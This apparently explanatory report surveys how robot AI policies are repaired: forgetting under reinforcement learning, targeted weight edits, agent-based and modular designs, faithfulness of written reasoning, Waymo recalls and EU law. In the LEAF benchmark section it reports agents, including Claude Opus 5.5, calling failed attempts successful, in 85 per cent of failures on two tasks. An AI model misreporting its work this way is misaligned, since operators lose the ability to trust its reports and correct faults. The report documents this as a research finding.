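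### Does reinforcement learning protect old skills?

Hu and colleagues suggest a reason why reinforcement learning did so much better than training on demonstrations. Imitation training raises the probability of the demonstrated movement even if the policy gave it a very low probability, which can require large changes to the policy. On-policy reinforcement learning only raises or lowers the probability of movements that the policy already tries, so the policy's behaviour moves away from the original gradually.

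The drawback of this protection is that the policy can reinforce only movements it already makes. If it makes the right movement once in 1,000 attempts, 500 attempts will probably not include it, leaving no success to reinforce. A demonstration would supply the movement immediately. Hu and colleagues also used around 50,000 simulated attempts, far more than anyone is likely to run on a real arm for one repair.

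Their result also depended on LoRA and a large pretrained model. When reinforcement learning updated all the weights, the loss rose to 40.9 points and success on tasks outside the training sequence fell to zero. The small number of trainable weights doesn't fully explain the difference, since LoRA with a rank of 512 lost only 0.6 points. Without LoRA, training changed some layers in a far more complicated way than others, and Hu and colleagues suspect that this overwrote old skills.

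RECAP may not have the same protection, because its training isn't on-policy. It uses reinforcement learning to determine which movements were good, but then trains on old attempts, demonstrations and human takeovers.

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute the optimistic view for vision-language models. They argue that earlier tests used old or narrow tasks, which a model may already have been trained on in pretraining and could therefore retain easily. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on five recent sets of questions, one after another, including medical images, navigation and financial charts. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Hu and colleagues used, accuracy averaged 59.3 per cent just after the model learned each set and 48.5 per cent at the end. With a newer method, GSPO, it fell from 70.1 to 55.9 per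 cent. Accuracy fell most with supervised training, from 62.8 to 40.3 per cent.

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised training, but still a lot. The variety and novelty of the tasks could explain why Hu and colleagues saw almost no loss on LIBERO. However, the models and types of output are also not the same, and answering questions about charts is very different from moving a robot arm. A test of on-policy reinforcement learning on varied real-robot tasks would be more informative than either result.

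Luo and colleagues also found that a common safeguard slowed learning without reliably reducing forgetting. Developers often penalize the new policy when its outputs differ too much from the old one's, but they measure the difference on data from the new task. In the gripper example, they would be measuring how much the policy's handling of bowls had changed, even though it was the handling of cups that got worse.

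All these experiments taught new tasks. A repair usually changes how the robot does a task it already knows, so it may do less damage, or it may mainly make the robot fail at that task in situations it used to handle. After training, a developer has to test both that task and the others.

### Changing fewer weights

If an update changed only the weights responsible for the faulty behaviour, the policy might keep its other skills without replay. Luo and colleagues tried a version of this by protecting important weights instead of selecting which ones to update. After each task, their method marks the weights that changed most, on the assumption that these matter most for what the model has just learned, and penalises later changes to them. This raised final accuracy from 55.9 to 67.3 per cent. The gain depended on which weights were protected, since protecting the same number of randomly chosen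 weights had almost no effect (56.2 per cent).

In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) selected parts of the network to train for tasks on a real robot arm. Each layer of a VLA's backbone contains several attention heads, small units that control which parts of the input are combined. π0 and π0.5 each have 144 heads. The researchers recorded every head's activations during 20 demonstrations of a task. For each moment in a demonstration, they found the moments in other demonstrations where the head's activations were most similar, and averaged the person's movements at those moments. If this average was close to the movement the person actually made at the original moment, the head seemed to carry information relevant to the task.

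They then fine-tuned the 20 best heads, together with the feed-forward parts of the layers containing them. They call this "Robotic Steering", although it changes the weights rather than intervening while the robot runs. They compared it with LoRA applied to all the heads. Each figure comes from 40 trials.

| Task | π0, all heads | π0, selected heads | π0.5, all heads | π0.5, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
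| Put a marker in a mug | 75% | 80% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Press a button hard | 45% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Pick up a cube | 75% | 90% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Put a cube in a bowl | 60% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Push a cup to a bowl | 10% | 17.5% | 20% | 27.5% |

The narrower update did better in nine of the ten comparisons while training 96 per cent fewer weights. The pattern is consistent, although several of the differences amount to only a few trials.

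The update may have affected skills other than the one being trained. When Mitra and colleagues trained both the selected heads and the feed-forward parts, the robot put the marker in the mug 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when they trained the heads alone. The feed-forward parts serve the whole layer, so other skills use them too. The experiments measured how well the robot learned new tasks, but did not compare its older skills before and after the update.

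The results for π0.5 show signs of interference. When only selected heads were trained, the policy picked up a mug, a task it had not practised, in 65 per cent of trials after training on the marker task alone. After training on both the marker and cube-in-bowl tasks, that rate fell to 12.5 or 20 per cent, depending on how the researchers chose the heads. When all heads were trained, it fell from 42.5 per cent to zero. Selecting heads seems to reduce the interference but not prevent it.

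Researchers have gone further with language models, changing a single stored fact by calculating an edit to one weight matrix directly. Suppose a layer turns the input $k$ into $Wk$, and the editor wants the output $v$ instead. The smallest change that achieves this is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

For the gripper, with the bowl as $k$ and 8 cm as $v$, this gives the change $(2, 2)$. Training on bowls produced the same change, so the edit also makes the output for the cup wrong in the same way. An editor who knows about the cup can require its output to stay fixed, which gives $(0, 4)$, but then has to list everything else that should stay the same.

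The studies of selected heads and of steering don't show that such edits work on robots, because Mitra and colleagues still found their new weights by training on demonstrations, and steering doesn't change the weights. The correction is also harder to specify for a robot's mistake than for a wrong fact. An editor can correct a capital city with one new answer, but to stop a gripper closing short of a bowl, the editor needs the right movement for every place the bowl might be.

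## Are robots built from readable parts easier to repair?

End-to-end policies are hard to edit partly because developers can't tell which weights caused a mistake. Some developers avoid this problem by building the robot around steps that people can read, such as a written plan, a program or a formula with named variables. A readable step helps with repair only if developers can find the fault by reading it and can change the robot's movements as intended by editing it. Several recent designs meet only one of these conditions.

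### Agents that write commands and code

A general-purpose AI agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop with a set of tools, can control a robot much as it uses a computer. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents three tools for a simulated arm: one moves the gripper to coordinates the agent chooses, one runs code, and one opens camera images. After each movement, the agent gets two new images and the arm's measured position, then decides what to do next. Ordinary control software works out the joint movements, so a person can read every target the agent chose and the notes it wrote about each one.

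LEAF has 40 tasks, each with a hidden obstacle that makes the obvious approach fail. In one, a card lies flat on a board and is too thin to grasp from above. After failing once, GPT-6 Astra slid the card to the edge of the board and gripped the part that stuck out. Five of the benchmark's six levels each cover one kind of obstacle, and the sixth chains several together.

| Level | What goes wrong | GPT-6 Astra's success on the first attempt |
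|---|---|---|
| 1 | The camera and gripper are misaligned | 88.9% |
| 2 | Something disturbs the scene, and the robot has to restore it | 70.0% |
| 3 | The usual strategy can't work, as with the card | 91.7% |
| 4 | An object's shape is deceptive, or a transparent lid is in the way | 20.0% |
| 5 | Weight, friction or softness is not what it seems | 33.3% |
| 6 | Several obstacles follow one another | 28% |

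Over 120 cases, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt 50.0 per cent of the time and within three attempts 86.7 per cent of the time. In most of its first-attempt successes, it made a mistake and corrected it during the attempt.

Some of the gain from later attempts came simply from trying again. Xie and colleagues tested this on tasks where the simulator resets the scene after a failure. Astra's success rate rose from 45 to 62 per cent when a fresh agent with no memory of the failure made each retry, and to 86 per cent when the agent kept its history. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on remembering what had happened. A version of π0.5 fine-tuned on successful LEAF attempts was tested on a smaller set of 31 cases. It succeeded in 6.5 per cent of them on the first attempt and 22.6 per cent within three attempts.

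The agents could usually carry out a repair once they were told the cause of the failure, but they often failed to find the cause themselves, even with a full record of their own actions. Xie and colleagues restarted agents after failures at levels 4 and 5. When told only that the attempt had failed, Astra recovered in 29 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 43 per cent. When also told the hidden cause, Astra recovered in 71 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 93 per cent.

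The written record can also mislead a person. In one task, Opus lowered a cube into a box, met resistance, assumed the cube had reached the floor of the box and let go. It then reported the cubes as "all resting flat and verified", but two of them were lying on a transparent lid. Anyone who read only this conclusion would have believed it, although a careful reader of the full record could have noticed that the gripper had stopped too high. On this task and a similar one, agents claimed success in 85 per cent of their failed attempts.

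Readable agents are easier to change. Xie and colleagues turned lessons from the failures into a few written rules. Under these rules, the agent should test its assumptions with small, reversible movements, recheck finished steps, and change at least one important physical choice after a failure. With the rules, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate within three attempts rose from 75.0 to 90.0 per cent without any training. But the rules came from failures on the same benchmark, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

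### Precise control

The weakness of these agents is clear on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with 42 tasks for a two-armed robot. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) compared 40 trained robot policies with GPT-6 Astra, which chose every gripper target itself. The table shows success rates for Astra and for DM0.5, the best of the 40 in September.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
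|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Long tasks | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

Astra arranged number blocks to make the largest number in 60 per cent of attempts, while no trained policy reached 5 per cent. But it built a tower in only 2 per cent of attempts, while the best policy succeeded in 78.7 per cent. In one attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. Astra had a slight advantage in the comparison because it also received a written description of each task and how it was scored. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing on real hardware after Astra's movements damaged equipment.

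Developers have since improved the results greatly by changing the software around the model. *HexaShell* (2026) kept GPT-6 Astra but changed its tools, prompt and control loop, and reported 69.9 per cent success. That figure comes from the team's own runs on public layouts, while the 22.48 per cent is an official result, so the two aren't strictly comparable. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent has since taken the lead on the RoboDojo leaderboard with 87.52 per cent, while the best VLA has 43.44 per cent.

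Precision has improved too, though by how much is less certain. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports a success rate on the precision tasks of 38.25 per cent for an agent called PyRUA-Lean and 74.00 per cent for its own system, which runs saved programs. The second figure needs checking, because the system's reported overall success rate is too high to be the average of its results on the five types of task.

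### A black box at the bottom

Many systems with a readable plan use a trained policy to control the movement. In one set-up described in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), π0.5 proposed each movement and Astra either kept or corrected it. Over 50 attempts, 85.6 per cent of the control steps came from π0.5 unchanged. If the gripper closes short of a bowl during one of those steps, the log will show that Astra accepted the movement, but not whether π0.5 had misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early.

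Wang and colleagues studied kitchen robots that combined a readable language-model planner with a VLA that was not readable. After tracing the failures, the team added aids that more than doubled the success rate without any change to the VLA. The improvement held up on attempts that they hadn't used during development. The same approach raised success from 14.0 to 37.0 per cent on five tasks from another benchmark, BEHAVIOR-1K. This is some of the best evidence that readable parts make repair easier, because the team found particular faults, fixed them, and saw the gain carry over.

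But nearly all the remaining failures were in manipulation, which the VLA mostly handles. The full system also did only about as well as the strongest end-to-end VLA on the same tasks.

Adding conventional parts can help even when nobody has traced each failure to its cause. In *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026), a robot that switched between a motion planner and a VLA made 113 per cent more progress on BEHAVIOR-1K tasks than one that used a VLA to control its whole body throughout. Replacing a part with a better one does not reliably help, though. *PLanAR* (2026) tested a modular system and found that choosing a strong model for each job did not always beat using one good model for everything.

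### Policies whose structure a user can edit

In a different approach, the learned policy itself is a readable formula. Suppose a car should hold a steady speed. A policy for this could be

$$\text{accelerator} = w\,(v_{\text{target}} - v)$$

where $v$ is the current speed. With a target of 60, a speed of 40 and $w = 0.01$, the accelerator is set to 0.2. A person can see which quantities the policy uses and how, and a rule with no brake light in it can't learn to brake because the brake light is on.

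*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) uses a language model to write such formulas from ordinary instructions like "slow down before turns", then sets the weights from demonstrations. The user can read a summary, test the policy and add more instructions or demonstrations.

In a test of InterPReT, 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, each taught a car to drive in a racing game. Half used InterPReT, and the other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. On the practice track the two groups' cars drove about equally fast, with average speeds of 51.5 and 49.6, but the InterPReT group used 44 per cent less demonstration data. The InterPReT group's policies were also faster when conditions changed, by 8.1 on new tracks, by 8.5 from awkward starting positions and by 11.0 when the researchers added noise to the controls. The groups rated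 the two systems as equally easy to use.

Some users learned to edit the policy through its variables. One user read a summary that mentioned a variable called "border", which marked sharp corners, and then asked for maximum speed wherever "border<0.4". The language model put that exact condition into the code.

The study's results on editing are encouraging, but it didn't test repair directly. The InterPReT policies got faster by an average of 1.2 with each new version, but Zhu and colleagues did not report the corresponding figure for the other group. After each new instruction, the language model rewrites the structure from the full list of instructions, and training then resets the weights. An edit could therefore change behaviour that the user was happy with, and the study did not measure how often this happened.

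The game also gave the policy readable inputs, such as the car's speed and the position of the road. A robot arm would first have to estimate similar quantities from camera images, which would bring back the perception errors of older modular robots. It may also be hard to name the variables that matter when a gripper prises the lid off a cup.

### A separate policy for each task

A developer could also limit the damage from an update by giving each task its own policy. *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models of Robot Behavior* (Sheidlower, Aronson and Short, 2024) proposed an early version of this, called Diffusion for Policy Parameters. A large model takes a description of a task and generates the weights of a small network, which alone controls the robot and does only that task. The large model generates the weights by refining random noise, much as a diffusion policy generates a movement.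 If the user later retrains the small network, the robot's other tasks don't change, because they don't use those weights.

To train the generator, Sheidlower and colleagues first trained about 74,000 small policies on 64 tasks in a five-by-five grid world, such as going to a door of a certain colour. The generated policies earned an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.20 for random movement and at least 0.85 for the training policies. When 16 generated policies voted on each move, the average rose to 0.89. All the tasks tested were in the training set, so the results don't show that the method can produce a policy for a new task. Moving through a grid world is also very different from controlling a robot arm.

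Later work offers simpler ways to keep tasks separate. One is to fine-tune a separate copy of a large policy for each task. This avoided the severe forgetting that π0.5 showed when one copy learned five real tasks one after another. A coding agent can also save a separate program for each task, which a developer can edit without retraining. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of robot agents, reports that one agent solved all 30 test cases with its programs and 19 without them. However, if programs share a function, changing it affects all of them.

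If separate policies all close the gripper too early, the developer has to fix each one. A shared network might need only one correction, and what it learns from picking up cups may help it pick up bowls.

### Do movements follow the written reasoning?

Some VLAs write a few sentences about the scene and the next step before they move. Wu and colleagues found that such a policy can write the right plan and then do something else, so correcting these robots may not be as easy as rewriting a wrong sentence. More recent tests edited the text to see whether the movement changed.

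*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, which writes its reasoning before every ten movements. The study used ten LIBERO tasks that share one scene, so only the words determine the goal. It swapped object names, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", and ran 600 attempts in each condition.

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
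|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Replaced with reasoning for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the reasoning text, so that text clearly affects what the robot does. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring the success rate to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it stayed 38 points below.

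In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) got a much less hopeful result with the same policy. They trained a second network to recognise when the reasoning was going wrong and to steer the choice of words. The accuracy of statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but task success over 1,509 attempts with correct instructions went from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent. In a smaller test with 100 attempts per condition, the robot succeeded 86 times with its own reasoning, 89 with accurate reasoning, 90 with gibberish and 91 with none. Chance could explain these differences.

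They also compared the text with the movement of the gripper's fingers. When the policy wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way during the next ten movements in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent and barely moved in the rest. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, because a robot can write that it will grasp an object while still on its way there, but the opposite movements are harder to explain.

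The two studies are consistent if DeepThinkVLA uses the text mainly to decide which object to go for. When Trinh and colleagues swapped the object names in the reasoning on other groups of LIBERO tasks, where the scene determines more of the goal, scores fell by only 3.2 to 6.2 points. Karnik and colleagues always gave the policy the correct instruction, which already named the object. If this explanation is right, an operator could edit the text to redirect the arm from the wrong bowl to the right one, but probably couldn't use it to stop the gripper from closing too soon.

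Other policies depend more on what they write. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people corrected the reasoning of a policy trained to reason in text, raising its success on the hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent. Karnik and colleagues also corrected the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. Its collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent on the 300 simulated drives where it had strayed furthest from the recorded route, but did not clearly change over all 888 drives. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), replacing a model's reasoning cut its score for navigation decisions from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. The average error in its planned path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, so here too the text seems to affect the decision more than the details of the movement.

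A model's written reasoning can match the robot's movement without having caused it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model could choose a movement some other way and write a plausible reason for it. In the study, a person compared 200 pairs of responses from the Alpamayo family of models, before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved even where the reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. A developer who wants to use written reasoning for repairs therefore has to test whether editing it changes what the robot does, separately for each policy and each kind of correction.

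### What readable steps cost

Each readable step passes on only the information its designers thought to include. For example, the goal On(crackers, tray) in the system built by Shen and colleagues doesn't specify which way up the packet should be. They had to define a new symbol and a new skill to make the robot wipe a whiteboard. An end-to-end policy can use anything in the image that helped in training, including details nobody has a name for. This was one reason the early end-to-end robots did much better than a version that passed on only an object's estimated position and orientation.

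Failures can also occur when one part hands over to another. A planner can leave the arm in a position from which the next trained skill doesn't work, even though each part works when tested alone. Developers can instead train an end-to-end policy on the whole sequence so that earlier movements prepare for later ones, but this doesn't happen automatically, since π0.5 had trouble switching tasks.

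Slowness is probably the hardest drawback to avoid. The modular robot of Shen and colleagues looks at the scene once, plans everything and then moves without looking again. Most of its failures came from grasps that proved unstable during this blind phase, while the version of π0.5 they compared it with could react to new images. Dong and colleagues put a VLA's decision time at about 0.2 seconds and an agent's at tens of seconds. An object on a conveyor moving at 5 cm a second travels 1 cm while the VLA decides, and a metre if an agent takes 20 seconds.

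Written reasoning causes a smaller delay, but removing that delay can weaken the link between the text and the movement. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures this link by making a policy act after only part of its reasoning and checking how much the movement differs from the one it makes after the full reasoning. One version saves time by writing the reasoning in the background while the robot moves, and its movements generally depended less on the text.

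## Who can repair a robot after it has been deployed?

Most of the repairs described so far took place in laboratories, where one team owned the arm, had the weights of the policy and could retrain it. A deployed robot usually involves several parties, each with access to only part of the system.

- **The person beside the robot** can stop it, give it another instruction or take over the controls.
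- **The site operator**, such as a warehouse company, can change settings, read whatever logs the developer provides, choose which skills the robot uses and keep it away from jobs it does badly.
- **The integrator**, who sets the robot up for a particular site, can fine-tune the policy if the developer has supplied the weights or a way to train them.
- **The developer** can change everything, including the original training data.

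A method like Gravity Control lets an operator change the network's activations with a sentence, but only if someone with access to the network has built the method in.

Repairs tend to take longer the deeper they go into the system. In the experiments described earlier, an instruction that took about a minute to write corrected the xArm7's missed grasps. Moving a modular system to another arm, the kind of job an integrator does, took a few hours. Training away one folding mistake with RECAP took 1,200 attempts.

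Those researchers had every kind of access at once, so their cases are a weak guide to what a warehouse can do with robots it has bought. According to an article in 新智元, a warehouse usually can't stop work or identify the fault, so it uploads its data and waits for the next version of the model. Correcting a fault through retraining reportedly takes days or weeks. 新智元 has a reason to make retraining sound slow, because its article promotes Gravity Control, but the practices it lists at other companies fit the description. Nvidia normally fine-tunes the GR00T base model for each site, and Agility Robotics feeds data from more than 65,000 hours of work by its Digit robots back into its models.

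Even a low error rate keeps people busy while they wait for a repair. If a picking station makes 3,000 grasps a day and 1 per cent go slightly wrong, someone has to step in 30 times a day.

A person can help a deployed robot remotely. According to 新智元, 1X Technologies offers an "Expert Mode" for its NEO robot, in which a worker takes over through virtual-reality equipment when NEO meets a task it can't do. The worker may well finish the task, but the policy gets no better at it unless the company later trains it on a recording of the session.

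### Waymo's school-bus recall

Robot-arm companies publish little about repairs in the field. The best public record comes from driverless cars, because Waymo has to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. In the two detailed reports, on school buses and construction zones, Waymo didn't state which functions use trained networks or describe the system as end-to-end. The reports are therefore evidence about repairing a working fleet, but only indirect evidence about repairing a policy like π0.5.

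The first case began with a software update that Waymo released on 20 August 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars already had features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses, but that the update changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

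So a change to one function spoiled a behaviour that depended on another, much as training on bowls spoiled the grip on the cup. The difference is that Waymo's engineers could say which functions had interacted. They found the cause in October, about a month after the first known incident on 22 September. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected car had it by 17 November. That made eight weeks from the first known incident to the last repaired car. Waymo filed the recall in December, when there was nothing left to install. (A software recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and the cars needn't go to a garage.)

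The people affected had much less power to change anything. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off buses. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) then asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to.

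Incidents continued after the fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport-accident investigator, the NTSB, describes one on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody crashed, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's remote assistants give information or advice while the car does the driving, unlike in 1X's Expert Mode.

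In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents came after Waymo had finished installing its software fix. That is hard to interpret without the incident counts, which NHTSA keeps confidential. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the twelve months after it, 60 per cent would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by three quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post on the regulator's filing, quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has yet to determine what caused the later incidents or whether the fix was adequate.

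### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction has lasted longer. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These different faults look the same from outside, just as different faults can make the gripper close short of the bowl.

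Waymo's repair addressed both possibilities. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also improved its advance information about planned works and made more remote assistance available. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents and began to resume it on 25 June, just over five weeks later.

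Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight new closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Another Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson points out that the new incidents followed the restrictions and corrections made after May. The ban stays until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action.

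Waymo stopped freeway trips in its other US markets too. On 19 November it filed a recall over closed freeway lanes. It had no fix then and was still working on one on 30 November. According to Rivers, the recall covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet.

A second recall filed that day concerned a correction from someone beside the robot, in this case hand signals, which the software has to perceive and remember. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but had a collision after something briefly blocked the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November.

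The table sets these recalls beside one for flooded roads, which NHTSA also acknowledged before Waymo had a final remedy.

| Recall | What Waymo did first | Software fix |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Installed the fix | On every car by 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Tightened weather limits and updated maps | In development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | Restricted freeway driving | On every car by 29 June 2026 |
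| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Stopped freeway driving | Still in development on 30 November |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | Installed the fix | Complete by 6 November 2026 |

In three of the five cases, the first repair changed where or when the cars drove. A site operator could similarly restrict a robot arm that keeps dropping glasses, by giving it only plastic cups until the developer has a fix. This requires no diagnosis, but the operator loses whatever the robot was earning from handling glasses.

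Waymo is also close to a best case for repair speed. It develops the software, owns the cars and runs the service, so it can collect the recordings, change the code and update every car itself. When a warehouse buys an arm from one company with a policy from another, those steps involve at least three organisations and probably contracts.

### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws directly affect who must be able to stop, inspect and change a robot. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers the robot as a machine and applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the Act's original text, those duties apply to AI built into machinery from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them by up to a year, so companies should check the amended text before planning around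 the 2027 date.

The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines. It also has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. These must stay within a defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct them in order to keep them safe. Manufacturers have to make two kinds of record possible:

- a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software installed after the sale, available for five years after each upload;
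- data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, kept for one year.

These records exist to show that the machine complies with the regulation. They would help explain why an arm failed to stop for a person. They needn't contain the camera images or activations that a developer would want after a missed grasp, because grasping a bowl isn't a safety function.

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must record events automatically, and the organisation using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard or override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. A provider that finds its system breaks the rules must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

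Both laws also affect who may want to attempt a repair, because someone who substantially modifies a machine or a high-risk AI system can take on the legal duties of its manufacturer or provider. Under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so an integrator who fine-tunes a policy on 100 new demonstrations would want to know whether the developer had allowed for that. A one-sentence correction within limits set by the developer looks much safer legally, though neither law mentions such a case.

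The high-risk duties may not apply to many robot policies. They generally cover AI in a machine only if the machine needs an outside assessment and the AI either serves a safety function or is itself the regulated product. A VLA that chooses an arm's movements might not be covered if a separate conventional system limits the arm's speed and stops it near people.

### Do existing rules fit general-purpose robots?

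Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, argue that rules written for industrial robots are poorly suited to highly autonomous systems that learn continuously, because regulators' usual methods of testing and assurance don't work well on them. They add that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlap in confusing ways. They propose measures including mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability, and industry standards to fill the gap until legislation arrives.

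A manufacturer can meet the requirement of a defined task for a welding robot by specifying the task and testing the robot on it. But a vision-language-action (VLA) model accepts any written instruction, and its success can depend on the camera's position, so nobody can test every combination of instruction and camera position before the sale.

Perlo and colleagues, however, also describe these robots as an evolution of traditional robotics, and warn that new rules written without regard to existing ones could make safety worse. Continuous learning is also less common than the argument suggests. Most policies discussed here stay frozen between updates, so a company can log and test each update separately.

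The Waymo cases also give some support to relying on existing powers. California's regulator took the cars off the freeways because of where they had driven, without needing to know how any network had produced the behaviour. But its action depended on incidents other people could see. School buses carry cameras, police officers write tickets and other drivers post videos. A robot that breaks a glass in someone's kitchen leaves no public record unless the owner or the company reports it.

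How much to test after an update is harder to decide. π0.5 lost earlier skills when researchers trained it on new ones without replay, so an inspector who checked only the repaired task could approve a robot that had become worse at other tasks. Retesting every skill after every correction would catch more of these losses, but it could take longer than the repair. It would also miss faults in situations nobody had thought to test. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its software predicted the behavior of other road users, and the fault appeared near stopped school buses.
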